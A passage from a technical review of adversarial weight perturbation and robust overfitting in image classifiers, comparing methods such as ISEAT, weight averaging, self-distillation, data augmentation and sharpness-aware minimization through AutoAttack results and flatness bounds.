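Their other version computes a weight shift from images with a loss of at most 1.5. It differs from Robust Weight Perturbation in the final update, which uses the unshifted weights for images above the threshold. It reached 50.7% under AutoAttack on the PreAct ResNet-18, 2.7 points above plain AT. In Kim and colleagues' benchmark, ordinary AWP reached 50.8% on a ResNet-18, so selecting images brought no visible advantage at that network size.

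### Images near the decision boundary

Images can be ranked by their distance from the decision boundary instead of by loss. GAIRAT, an earlier form of adversarial training, estimates this distance by counting how many PGD steps it takes to fool the network on an image, and gives more weight in the loss to images that need few steps. It has the same problem as loss scaling, with an accuracy of 63.3% under ten-step PGD but 30.0% under AutoAttack.

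Jiang and Chiang (2024), in *Geometry-aware Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, applied the distance measure to the weight perturbation instead of the loss. They argue that the perturbation should act on images that are close to the boundary and have a low adversarial risk. These conditions tend to conflict, because images near the boundary are usually easier to attack. Together, they presumably favor images that the network classifies correctly under attack by a small margin.

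Their comparison is also a useful outside check on the thresholded methods, because it uses AutoAttack throughout:

| Data set | Limit | AWP | MLCAT with weight shift | Robust Weight Perturbation | Geometry-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | per pixel | 54.64% | 53.45% | 55.53% | 56.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | per pixel | 29.99% | 29.49% | 30.30% | 30.91% |
| SVHN | per pixel | 55.83% | 53.47% | 54.28% | 56.01% |
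| CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ | 74.21% | 72.45% | 74.41% | 74.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | $L_2$ | 45.89% | 45.97% | 46.07% | 46.71% |
| SVHN | $L_2$ | 68.80% | 68.99% | 68.95% | 69.71% |

Robust Weight Perturbation beats AWP by less than a point in five of the six settings. It loses by 1.6 points in the other, SVHN with the per-pixel limit, where Yu and colleagues had found a clear gain under PGD-20. The geometry-aware method leads in all six settings, by an average of 0.8 points over AWP. But that lead didn't hold in another set of experiments by Jiang and Chiang, where AWP scored 50.16% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the geometry-aware method 50.01%, and plain AT 47.0%.

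### Protecting the most vulnerable images

Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, take nearly the opposite view. They define an image's vulnerability as the rise in its loss under attack:

$$\mathrm{AV}_i = \ell\big(f_w(x_i'), y_i\big) - \ell\big(f_w(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Adversarial training can lower the total loss by making some images more vulnerable, as long as others improve by more. Li and Spratling call this the robust shortcut. In a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, vulnerability became more uneven across images as training went on. At the most robust checkpoint, an attack within the limit succeeded on about 20% of the training images. About 14% kept their predicted label however far the attack pushed along its chosen direction, even when a person could no longer recognize the picture.

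To test whether this unevenness affects robustness, they fine-tuned a trained network with an extra penalty on the most vulnerable tenth of each batch. The penalty was the squared difference between the network's scores for the clean and the attacked image. As they strengthened it, vulnerability became more even and robust test accuracy rose, but clean accuracy fell. Robust accuracy under 50-step PGD reached 56.0% with the penalty, compared with 51.8% for plain AT and 54.7% for AWP. AWP also reduces the unevenness, cutting the share of training images whose loss rises by at least 1 under attack from 12.4% to 5.5%.

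Their full method, instance-adaptive smoothness enhanced adversarial training (ISEAT), computes the weight shift $v$ from the whole batch, as AWP does. It adds to the adversarial loss the penalty

$$\lambda\, a_i \,\big\|f_{w+v}(x_i') - f_w(x_i)\big\|^2$$

The factor $\lambda$ sets the overall strength, and $a_i$ falls in equal steps from 1 for the most vulnerable image in the batch to nearly 0 for the least vulnerable. The penalty trains the network to give an attacked image at shifted weights the same scores as the clean image at the original weights.

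ISEAT reached 56.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on a WRN-34-10, compared with published results of 54.0% for AWP and 54.6% for Robust Weight Perturbation. It was only slightly ahead of the 56.2% that Wu and colleagues reported for TRADES with AWP. In the ISEAT paper's timings, ISEAT took 18% longer to train than plain AT, while AWP took 9% longer.

Little of this improvement comes from the choice of images. Li and Spratling fine-tuned the same network with different parts of the method. Plain AT scored 53.42%, weight perturbation alone 55.26%, the penalty with equal weights for all images 56.20%, and the penalty with unequal weights 56.46%. The unequal weights account for 0.26 of the 3.04 points gained, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.19 between runs.

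Li and Spratling argue that Robust Weight Perturbation contradicts their findings because it puts more pressure on images that are already too robust. The contradiction is only partial, because low loss and low vulnerability are different properties. An image whose loss rises from 0.1 to 1.2 under attack is vulnerable but still falls below Robust Weight Perturbation's threshold of 1.7, so both methods act on it. An image whose loss rises from 3.0 to 3.1 is barely vulnerable, and Robust Weight Perturbation leaves it out. The methods conflict on images that the network classifies confidently with or without an attack.

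### Easy images, hard images

Which training images the weight perturbation should act on depends on which ones cause robust overfitting. Xu and Zhang's curvature account doesn't identify them, because it describes the loss averaged over all training images.

Yu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to low-loss training images. They first varied the attack limit. The network overfitted under strong attacks, which produced a mix of high-loss and low-loss images, but not under weak attacks, where nearly all the images had low losses. They then found that, at the usual limit of 8/255, removing high-loss images around epoch 100 did not stop the overfitting, but removing low-loss images from the start of training eliminated it. They argue that the network becomes more robust during training, so the attack on some images is no longer strong enough to teach it anything useful.

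A thresholded weight shift keeps many losses from becoming very low. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports this for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Late in training, plain AT gave more than 40% of the training images a loss below 0.5, which means a probability above 61% for the correct label. With the weight-shift version of MLCAT, only about 20% had a loss that low at epoch 200.

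In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) attribute overfitting to hard training images. They ranked CIFAR-10 training images by average adversarial loss over all epochs, then trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on subsets of 10,000. Robust test accuracy never declined when they used the easiest 10,000. A random 10,000 produced the usual overfitting, and the hardest 10,000 produced much worse overfitting and a network that failed on the test set. Some of the hardest images were ambiguous or mislabelled.

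When Liu and colleagues trained on the full data set, the network fitted the easy images first. Late in training, the loss fell fastest on the hard images, while robust test error rose. They also proved for a simple linear model that training on harder examples gives a higher robust test error, and that the difference grows with the attack limit. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues compared adversarial training with ordinary training and found that adversarial training learns hard examples mainly by memorizing them.

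Yu and colleagues split the low-loss images into those that already had a low loss before the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 and those that reached one afterward. Robust overfitting came mainly from the second group. An image whose loss stays high for 100 epochs and then falls sharply has a high average loss, so Liu and colleagues would probably count it as hard. The two teams may therefore have observed the same event, in which the network finally memorizes images it couldn't fit before, but measured it over different periods. This could explain much of their disagreement.

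Some of the conflict remains, because removing high-loss images at epoch 100 didn't reduce overfitting, as it should have if hard images cause it. But that experiment also shrinks the training set, which can itself make overfitting worse, and it keeps images just below the cut-off. Removing low-loss images is equally hard to interpret. Once an image's loss falls below the cut-off, the network gets no further training on it, so the network can't memorize any image closely, whether easy or hard.

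The two explanations also suggest different remedies. Liu and colleagues gave hard images less weight in a faster form of adversarial training and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 44.5% to 46.2%. ISEAT puts its strongest penalty on vulnerable images, but the penalty doesn't use the label, so a network can keep that penalty low on a mislabelled image without learning the wrong label.

### Features that classes share

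Wei and colleagues instead blame the disappearance, late in training, of features that several classes share. These features also raise the scores of wrong classes. To compute a similarity score, they calculated how much each last-layer feature contributes to each class's score on attacked test images, compared these contributions between every pair of classes, and added up the positive similarities. On CIFAR-10, the similarity score fell from 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint to 9.0 at the end of training, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. At twice the usual attack limit, the similarity score started lower and fell less, from 17.5 to 8.4, and robust accuracy also fell less, from 31.3% to 28.1%.

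For real networks, this is a correlation between two declines. Wei and colleagues also proved, for a toy problem with three classes, that training against a strong enough attack gives shared features no weight, even though using them would make the classifier more robust.

This account fits the loss-range experiment. Shared features become harmful only when training pushes an already low loss lower, and a weight shift computed from low-loss images counteracts that push. The account does not depend on whether the images were easy or hard to begin with.

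### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The experiments so far vary either an image's current loss or its long-term difficulty. A decisive test would vary them separately. Researchers could first train a network with plain AT and record each image's average loss to fix its difficulty in advance. They would then train three new networks, switching AWP on at epoch 100 and computing the weight perturbation only from images whose current loss is below 1.7. One network would use only images that were easy in the first run, another only hard ones, and the third a random mixture. All three would use the same number of images and the same $\gamma$.

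If robust overfitting happens because the network memorizes hard images late in training, perturbing the weights with a shift computed from hard images should stop it, while a shift computed from easy images should not. If all images with a low loss contribute equally, the three networks should perform about equally well. Mislabelling a known share of the training images would show whether mislabelled images matter more than difficult images with correct labels.

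The same runs could test whether losing shared features causes overfitting. If it does, the similarity score should stay high in the networks that keep their robustness and fall in those that overfit. Robust accuracy would have to be measured with AutoAttack, at both the best and the last checkpoint, because PGD greatly overestimated the robustness of several of the methods above.

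## How does it compare with weight averaging and other remedies for robust overfitting?

AWP clearly outperforms the classic remedies for overfitting, but newer remedies come much closer. Averaging the weights over training usually adds one to two percentage points of accuracy under AutoAttack with almost no extra computation, although it doesn't stop robust overfitting. Data augmentation designed for adversarial training prevents most of the overfitting, and on a small network it reaches about the same robust accuracy as AWP. The benefits of AWP and weight averaging overlap, so AWP improves a network less if its weights are already averaged.

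### Weight penalties, cutout and mixup

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* compares AWP with four standard remedies on a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. An $L_1$ penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, and an $L_2$ penalty adds the sum of their squares. Cutout and mixup alter the training images. The table gives accuracy under PGD-20 with the per-pixel limit, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the number of gradient passes each remedy adds to the eleven in plain AT.

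| Training | Robust, best | Robust, last | Clean, best | Extra passes per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AT | 52.79% | 44.44% | 85.57% | none |
| $L_1$ penalty | 51.95% | 48.76% | 82.77% | none |
| $L_2$ penalty | 51.60% | 47.37% | 81.05% | none |
| Cutout | 52.78% | 50.37% | 80.99% | none |
| Mixup | 52.87% | 49.76% | 78.76% | none |
| AWP | 55.39% | 54.73% | 82.00% | 1 |

The other four methods all reduce robust overfitting, but only AWP clearly beats plain AT with early stopping. Mixup beats it by only 0.08 points, which is far smaller than the variation between runs. The other methods also lower clean accuracy by three to seven points, so AWP's loss of 3.6 points is fairly typical for this network.

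Against $L_2$-bounded attacks, mixup scores 70.11%, above the 69.15% of early-stopped AT, but AWP reaches 72.69%. With either of the two weight penalties, the last checkpoint scores about 63.7%, compared with 65.9% for plain AT.

The settings for the other remedies came from Rice and colleagues, who tried a range of strengths for each and looked for the lowest robust error at the end of training. Strength mattered because weak settings didn't prevent overfitting and strong ones kept the network from learning. A setting chosen for the last checkpoint may not be the best one for early stopping, which could put these remedies at a disadvantage in the "best" column. The disadvantage is probably small, because in Rice and colleagues' own runs the best checkpoints with the $L_2$ penalty, cutout and mixup were all within 0.4 points of plain AT. Under the $L_2$ limit, every method kept its settings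 from the per-pixel experiments.

### How weight averaging works

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, whose weights $w'$ are a running mean of the trained weights $w$. After each update, the program computes

$$w' \leftarrow \tau\, w' + (1-\tau)\, w$$

and the finished classifier uses $w'$. This version is an exponential moving average, in which older weights count for less and less. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the trace penalty on the Hessian, give 0.995 as the common value of $\tau$. The average then reaches back about 200 updates, or half an epoch on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images. Another version, stochastic weight averaging, gives equal influence to all the weights collected after a chosen epoch.

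Weight averaging needs no extra gradient and doesn't change the path that training takes. It helps by cancelling much of the weights' jitter around a low point of the loss. Suppose the loss has curvature 20 along some direction and the weights jitter along it with a standard deviation of 0.1. The jitter raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 20\times 0.1^2 = 0.1$ on average. Averaging ten independent positions cuts the variance to a tenth, so the rise falls to 0.01.

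This reduces the loss but not the curvature, which is 20 everywhere in the example. Averaging finds a flatter place only if the curvature varies. For example, a valley might have a level floor between −1 and 1 and steep walls on either side. Training with a high learning rate may bounce between points on the two walls, at about −1.1 and 1.1, whose mean, 0, is in the middle of the floor. AWP has to step uphill to detect a nearby wall, whereas averaging works only if training has already reached the walls on both sides. The averaged networks must also come from the same valley, since the mean of two networks from separate valleys could lie on the ridge between them.

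*Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) supports the jitter explanation for ordinary training. Averaging the weights reduced their noise enough to replace the last phase of learning-rate decay, and it largely kept networks from memorizing wrong labels. Both findings seem promising for adversarial training, where robust overfitting usually begins just after the learning rate drops.

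### Averaging in adversarial training

Weight averaging makes adversarially trained networks more robust. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.41 points, slightly more than the 1.11 points gained by switching from plain adversarial training to TRADES. The averaged network also reached about 50% robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack early in training.

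But weight averaging doesn't stop robust overfitting. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) shows that the averaged weights also lose robustness after the learning rate drops. According to *MEAT* (2024), which replaces the mean with a median, robust accuracy falls as fast with averaging as without it. It explains that every network added to the average late in training has overfitted, so the average has too. AWP changes the training path, and on CIFAR-10 it prevents most of the decline.

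Weight averaging is much more effective against catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse in one-step training, than against robust overfitting. Pan used the averaged weights, which stay robust through the collapse, as a safeguard during training. Combined with a modified one-step method, this prevented the collapse in every run. On CIFAR-100, the result was more robust than a multi-step reference method and took roughly half the computation. Averaging may help more here because a collapse takes only a few updates, too few to move the average far, while robust overfitting lasts for many epochs, and an average over half an epoch follows it closely.

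### Averaging with softened labels

*Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combined weight averaging with self-distillation. An ordinary training label assigns a probability of 1 to the correct class, which rewards the network for becoming ever more confident on its training images. Self-distillation also trains the network, called the student, to match the probabilities predicted by a teacher, which is an already trained network with the same architecture. The teacher's predictions assign some probability to similar classes.

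Across five data sets, two kinds of attack limit and three base methods, the combination raised clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points and robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points. The smallest robust gains are no larger than ordinary variation between runs. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the full combination nearly eliminates the difference between the best and last checkpoints on CIFAR-10. It adds that well-tuned self-distillation can reduce robust overfitting without averaging, while the effect of averaging may depend strongly on its starting epoch and decay rate. This fits the evidence that averaging alone doesn't stop the decline.

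The method requires much more computation if no teachers are available. The training command in its code, *Alleviate Robust Overfitting*, takes two pretrained networks as teachers, one trained adversarially and the other on clean images. Training the robust teacher for as long as the student roughly doubles the total computation, while AWP adds about a tenth.

*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023, a different team from the one that introduced AWP) avoids this cost by using the running average of the network as its own teacher. The method, ADR, mixes the averaged network's prediction with the true label and gives the prediction more weight as training goes on. Suppose the prediction would count for 80% of the label, but it gives "cat" 50% and the correct answer, "dog", only 30%. ADR subtracts the difference of 20 points, so the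 prediction counts for 60%. The new label is then 58% dog and 30% cat, so the correct class has the highest probability.

On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, ADR raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.81% to 50.38% at the best checkpoint and from 43.19% to 47.18% at the last checkpoint. It added about 2% to the training time. In the same timings, AWP added 12% to 14%, more than the 8% reported in the original AWP paper.

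### Stronger data augmentation

Adversarial training normally augments images only with random crops and horizontal flips. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, found that training a ResNet-18 without them lowered robust accuracy from 50.0% to 43.2%. For years, stronger transformations seemed to add little, as the results for cutout and mixup suggest.

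Li and Spratling (2023) showed that data augmentation alone can improve adversarial training. They distinguish an augmentation's hardness (how difficult the altered images are to learn) from its diversity. More diversity can improve both clean and robust accuracy, whereas more hardness can improve robustness up to a limit but lowers clean accuracy. Their augmentation, IDBH, combines shifted crops, changes of colour and shape, and random erasing of patches.

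*Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) reports results for IDBH at both checkpoints. Its proposed method, SimpleAT, also changes the loss and the learning-rate schedule. The table lists these results with those of Wu, Wang and Chen, all for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Training | Robust, best | Robust, last | Clean, best | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
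| Plain AT | 48.81% | 43.19% | 82.52% | none |
| ADR | 50.38% | 47.18% | 82.41% | about 2% more time |
| IDBH | 50.66% | 50.00% | 84.64% | no extra gradient passes |
| SimpleAT with IDBH | 51.54% | 51.54% | 84.84% | no extra gradient passes |

The rows come from two teams, so a difference of half a point between them means little. The drop from the best checkpoint to the last is a safer comparison. It is 5.6 points for plain AT and 0.7 for IDBH. In Kim and colleagues' benchmark, AWP reached 50.80% on the same architecture, so augmentation alone performs about as well as AWP on this network, without the loss of clean accuracy that AWP caused on a small network in the original experiments.

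It is difficult to choose how hard the transformed images should be. *AROID* (2023) describes the same trade-off that AWP has with its perturbation size. If the images become too hard for the network to fit, overfitting shrinks but accuracy and robustness both fall. The best level of hardness depends on the network and the training settings, so AROID trains a second model to choose the transformations for each image.

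### Do AWP and averaging add up?

Wu, Wang and Chen added weight averaging to adversarial training, then added AWP to the combination. These are their AutoAttack results, using early stopping on held-out images. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data set and network | Base method | Base alone | With averaging | With averaging and AWP | Added by AWP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
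| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AT | 48.81% | 49.93% | 50.72% | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | AT | 52.12% | 53.97% | 55.01% | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | AT | 24.95% | 26.27% | 27.36% | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | AT | 28.45% | 30.22% | 30.73% | 0.51 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | AT | 18.06% | 19.30% | 19.58% | 0.28 |
| Tiny ImageNet, WRN-34-10 | AT | 20.76% | 22.77% | 23.22% | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 50.10% | 51.10% | 51.25% | 0.15 |
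| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 24.71% | 25.61% | 26.54% | 0.93 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 17.35% | 17.69% | 17.66% | −0.03 |

AWP adds an average of 0.6 points to a network that already uses weight averaging. Other groups found that AWP without weight averaging usually adds two to three points on CIFAR-10, so the gain here is much smaller than usual.

Addepalli and colleagues tested the opposite order, adding weight averaging to TRADES networks that already used AWP. Averaging made little difference, changing AutoAttack accuracy by between −0.5 and +0.2 points in five comparisons on three data sets, with a mean close to zero.

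One possible reason is that both methods counteract noise in training. Averaging smooths out jitter in the weights, and Xu and Zhang found that AWP limits the growth in gradient variance that causes this jitter. Neither comparison includes all four combinations, so estimating the overlap requires combining results from different laboratories. Both comparisons also report robustness for AWP with averaging at only one checkpoint. AWP could still be worth adding for its protection late in training, which averaging doesn't provide.

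Softening the labels with ADR raised the accuracy of AT networks that already used both weight averaging and AWP by 0.1 to 1.1 points, with the largest gains on CIFAR-100. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, ADR lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Wu, Wang and Chen suggest that ADR has less to add to TRADES because TRADES already trains the network toward a softened target, the network's own prediction on the clean image.

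### Do AWP and augmentation add up?

Augmentation can help a network that already has AWP and averaging, but it must be applied carefully. Addepalli and colleagues applied AutoAugment to such a network and found that robust accuracy fell from 50.0% to 48.1% on a ResNet-18 and from 55.6% to 54.0% on a wide ResNet. Stutz and colleagues had found that AutoAugment made plain AT much more robust at the end of training. The results probably differ because a plain network overfits badly by the end of training, so the benefit of preventing overfitting outweighs any harm from AutoAugment, whereas a network with AWP and averaging has less overfitting to prevent.

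The harm comes from a mismatch between the training and test images. The network has to resist attacks that change individual pixels, and strong colour changes alter the statistics of those pixels. DAJAT, the remedy of Addepalli and colleagues, trains on an ordinary copy and one or more AutoAugment copies of each image, with separate normalization layers for the two kinds. Testing uses only the normalization layers for ordinary images. With three AutoAugment copies, sharing these layers between the two kinds lowered robust accuracy from 51.8% to 43.6%.

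DAJAT saves time by using two attack steps instead of ten, and computes the weight perturbation from the ordinary copy alone. The table shows its results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack. Every row uses AWP, and all but the first also use weight averaging.

| Training | Attack steps | Epochs | Clean | Robust | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 10 | 110 | 80.47% | 49.87% | 228 |
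| TRADES with averaging | 10 | 110 | 80.41% | 49.67% | 228 |
| TRADES with averaging | 10 | 200 | 81.99% | 51.45% | 228 |
| Two-step method, ordinary images | 2 | 110 | 82.41% | 49.80% | 95 |
| DAJAT, two AutoAugment copies | 2 per copy | 110 | 85.99% | 51.48% | 219 |

DAJAT gains 1.7 points of robust accuracy and 3.6 points of clean accuracy over the two-step method on ordinary images, but each epoch takes more than twice as long. It matches the robustness of the 200-epoch TRADES network in about half the total training time. When DAJAT also trained for 200 epochs, with up to five attack steps, its robust accuracy reached 52.50%.

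It is less certain that the robust gain comes from AutoAugment. As a control, Addepalli and colleagues trained on two ordinary copies of each image. They report two different results for this control, 49.88% and 51.30% accuracy under GAMA, an attack about as strong as AutoAttack. Training on one ordinary copy and one AutoAugment copy gave 51.27%. If the higher control figure is right, the extra copy accounts for the whole robust gain, whatever transformation it uses. The gain in clean accuracy is more certain, since training with an AutoAugment copy gave 85.6% and both control results were below 84%.

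## Can perturbing the weights alone make a network robust to attacks on its inputs?

Perturbing the weights alone gives a network some robustness, but only against attacks much smaller than the usual ones. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which shifts the weights during training but never attacks the images, clearly helps when no pixel value may change by more than 1/255. At 2/255 most of the benefit is gone. Adversarial training with a very weak attack protects the network much better and reduces clean accuracy only slightly.

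### Turning an input shift into a weight shift

The first layer of a network multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If an attacker adds $d$ to the input, the layer's output changes from $Wx$ to $Wx + Wd$. A change in the weights can have exactly the same effect. Let

$$V = \frac{W d\, x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad (W+V)\,x = Wx + Wd\,\frac{x^{\top}x}{\|x\|^2} = W(x+d)$$

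The later layers receive the same numbers either way, so the loss is the same. In the earlier one-weight example, the attacker moved the input from 1 to 0.5 with the weight at 2. Leaving the input at 1 and lowering the weight to 1 gives the same score.

The size of the equivalent weight shift is

$$\|V\| = \frac{\|Wd\|}{\|x\|} \le \|W\|\,\frac{\|d\|}{\|x\|}$$

A CIFAR-10 image typically has an $L_2$ norm of about 30. Changing every value by 8/255 shifts the image by 1.7, so the equivalent weight shift can be up to 5.8% of the layer's norm. AWP usually limits the weight shift to 0.5%. An $L_2$ attack of size 32/255 is equivalent to a weight shift of at most 0.4%, so weight perturbations of the usual size might protect against attacks that small.

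### One shift for many images

The equivalence holds for one image at a time, because $V$ depends on both $x$ and $d$, whereas AWP and SAM use a single weight shift for the whole batch.

A single shift could in principle imitate the attacks on a whole batch. It would have to satisfy $Vx_i = Wd_i$ for every image $i$, which is possible for 128 linearly independent images with 3,072 values each. But even if the images were at right angles to each other, the shift would be about $\sqrt{128} \approx 11$ times as long as for one image. For the 50,000 training images together, there is generally no such shift. A convolutional layer is even more restricted, because it applies the same few weights at every position in the image.

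Resistance to a small shared shift therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to a separate attack on each image.

### A bound on the input gradient

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, used the same first-layer structure to compare gradients. For a network with a single output $f$,

$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\|$$

If small weight changes hardly affect a network's output, small input changes can't affect it much either. With squared loss and a network that fits every training image exactly, the trace of the loss Hessian equals the average squared gradient of the output with respect to the weights. This trace is small at a flat minimum, which limits the average squared gradient with respect to the input.

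This result partly avoids the problem of the shared shift, because the trace adds up a squared gradient for each image, so gradients from different images can't cancel. But reducing the trace is not quite what SAM does in practice. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) cites theory in which SAM favours a low trace when each batch contains one image and both the learning rate and the weight shift are small, but practical training uses much larger batches.

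In Ma and Ying's experiments, the input and weight gradients were strongly correlated across networks trained with different learning rates and batch sizes. Chen and colleagues point out that the bound alone can't explain this correlation, because the factor $\|W\|^2/\min_i\|x_i\|^2$ also varies between networks. They add that with cross-entropy, the loss used in most adversarial training, large weights can make a minimum look flat even when the network generalizes poorly.

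### SAM without adversarial training

Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) tested the idea in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* by training a PreAct ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with ordinary training, SAM or adversarial training (AT), then attacking it with ten-step PGD. The results are averages over three runs, and $r$ is the radius of SAM's weight shift.

| Data set | Training | Clean | 1/255 per pixel | 2/255 per pixel | $L_2$, 32/255 |
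|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.6% | 39.6% | 8.9% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SAM, $r=0.1$ | 95.6% | 45.1% | 9.4% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | SAM, $r=0.4$ | 94.7% | 56.1% | 15.6% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | AT, $L_2$ limit 16/255 | 94.5% | 82.2% | 61.7% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | AT, per-pixel limit 8/255 | 84.2% | 81.5% | 78.4% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 76.9% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 21.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SAM, $r=0.4$ | 78.7% | 28.3% | 6.5% | 36.2% |
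| CIFAR-100 | AT, $L_2$ limit 16/255 | 74.8% | 52.8% | 31.4% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | AT, per-pixel limit 8/255 | 60.4% | 55.1% | 50.4% | 54.3% |

On CIFAR-10, SAM with the larger radius gains 16.5 points at 1/255 but only 6.7 at 2/255. With the smaller radius, it gains half a point at 2/255, which is about as much as results vary between runs.

Wei and colleagues didn't test SAM at 8/255, the usual limit. Robust accuracy can only fall as the limit grows, so their best SAM network can't exceed 15.6% there and probably scores close to zero. The benefit therefore most likely disappears between 2/255 and 8/255.

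They recommend SAM as a substitute for adversarial training that needs less computation, for cases where clean accuracy must not drop. Their own CIFAR-10 results weaken that case. Adversarial training with a tiny $L_2$ limit has almost the same clean accuracy as ordinary training, and under attack at 2/255 it is four times as accurate as SAM. On CIFAR-100 the choice is less clear, because training against the same weak attack lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points while SAM raises it by 1.8.

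SAM needs much less computation than AT with ten-step PGD, but about as much as AT with a one-step attack, which the comparison doesn't include.

### The check with AutoAttack

A flat loss can weaken the gradients that PGD relies on, so the gains under PGD might have overstated SAM's robustness. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested SAM against the stronger AutoAttack with an $L_2$ limit of 32/255. With $r = 0.4$, SAM raised accuracy from 31.7% to 51.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 11.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100. The gains under PGD at the same limit were 17.1 and 14.8 points, so weak gradients don't explain SAM's benefit at this small attack size.

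The paper's introduction gives a larger improvement for CIFAR-100, from 3.4% to 25.4%, but the 3.4% comes from a network trained with the Adam optimizer. The 11.4% from stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a fairer baseline. The paper also gives two CIFAR-10 accuracies for $r = 0.3$, 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another, so the results for different radii need some caution.

Other networks benefited less, with AutoAttack accuracy rising by 2.4 points on a wide ResNet and 2.9 on a vision transformer. On Tiny ImageNet, SAM raised AutoAttack accuracy from 2.5% to 10.3%, while AT with an $L_2$ limit of 128/255 reached 32.8%. AT also lowered clean accuracy there from 57.4% to 41.6%, a much larger drop than on CIFAR-10, though its training attack was much stronger than the tiny one above.

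### What the toy model predicts

Both SAM papers explain the effect with a simple classification problem. One feature has the correct sign with probability $p$, and a small attack can't flip it. Another $n$ features each carry a weak signal of average size $\eta$, which an attack of size $\epsilon$ can reduce. A robust classifier should rely more on the first feature. If $w^*$ is the weight that ordinary training gives it, relative to the others, the papers derive

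$$w^{\mathrm{AT}} = \frac{\eta}{\eta-\epsilon}\,w^*, \qquad w^{\mathrm{SAM}} \approx \left(1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\epsilon^2\right)w^*$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the input attack for AT and of the weight shift for SAM. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, AT doubles the weight on the robust feature, whereas SAM raises it by less than 0.2%.

The true effect of SAM in this model is even smaller, because the proofs drop a factor of $2n$ in an exponent. Restoring it changes $\tfrac{2}{3}\epsilon^2$ to $\epsilon^2/(3n)$. SAM still pushes the classifier in the right direction, but far too weakly to explain a gain of 20 points in a real network. In both the model and the experiments, though, an input attack is much more effective than a weight shift.

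### What flatness can guarantee

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, extended the link between input and weight shifts to deep networks. They split the network into a feature extractor $\phi$, which includes every layer but the last, and the last layer's weights $w$. An attack changes the features from $\phi(x)$ to $\phi(x')$, and a suitable change in $w$ has the same effect on that image's scores. Their measure of sharpness is

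$$\kappa = \|w\|^2\,\|\phi(x)\|^2 \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. This is the last-layer measure $B$ from earlier, with the weakness that Opazo found.

Suppose the attack has length at most $\delta$, the features change at most $L$ times as fast as the input, and the feature vector has length at least $c$. For inputs of length at most 1, with $k$ classes and $m$ features, Walter and colleagues derive

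$$\ell(x') - \ell(x) \le \frac{\delta^2L^2}{2c^2}\,\kappa + \frac{\delta^3L^6}{24c^3}\,km$$

A flatter loss shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. Even with $\kappa = 0$, the bound keeps the rise in loss below $a$ only for attacks of length up to

$$\delta = \frac{c}{L}\left(\frac{24a}{kmL^3}\right)^{1/3}$$

For example, a network might have 10 classes and 512 features, with $L = c = 100$ and $a = 0.69$, the lowest loss at which a network can be wrong. For an image scaled to length 1, the guaranteed radius is then 0.0015, or 0.15% of the image's length. An attack that changes each pixel by up to 8/255 can reach 5.8% of that length. Walter and colleagues don't intend the bound as a practical guarantee.

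The bound also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which removes a term containing the gradient. But at a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of individual images cancel out without each being zero. With cross-entropy, an image's gradient is zero only if the network gives the correct label a probability of exactly 1, which finite weights can't produce. The missing term is proportional to $\delta$, so it matters most for the smallest attacks.

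### Flat regions full of wrong answers

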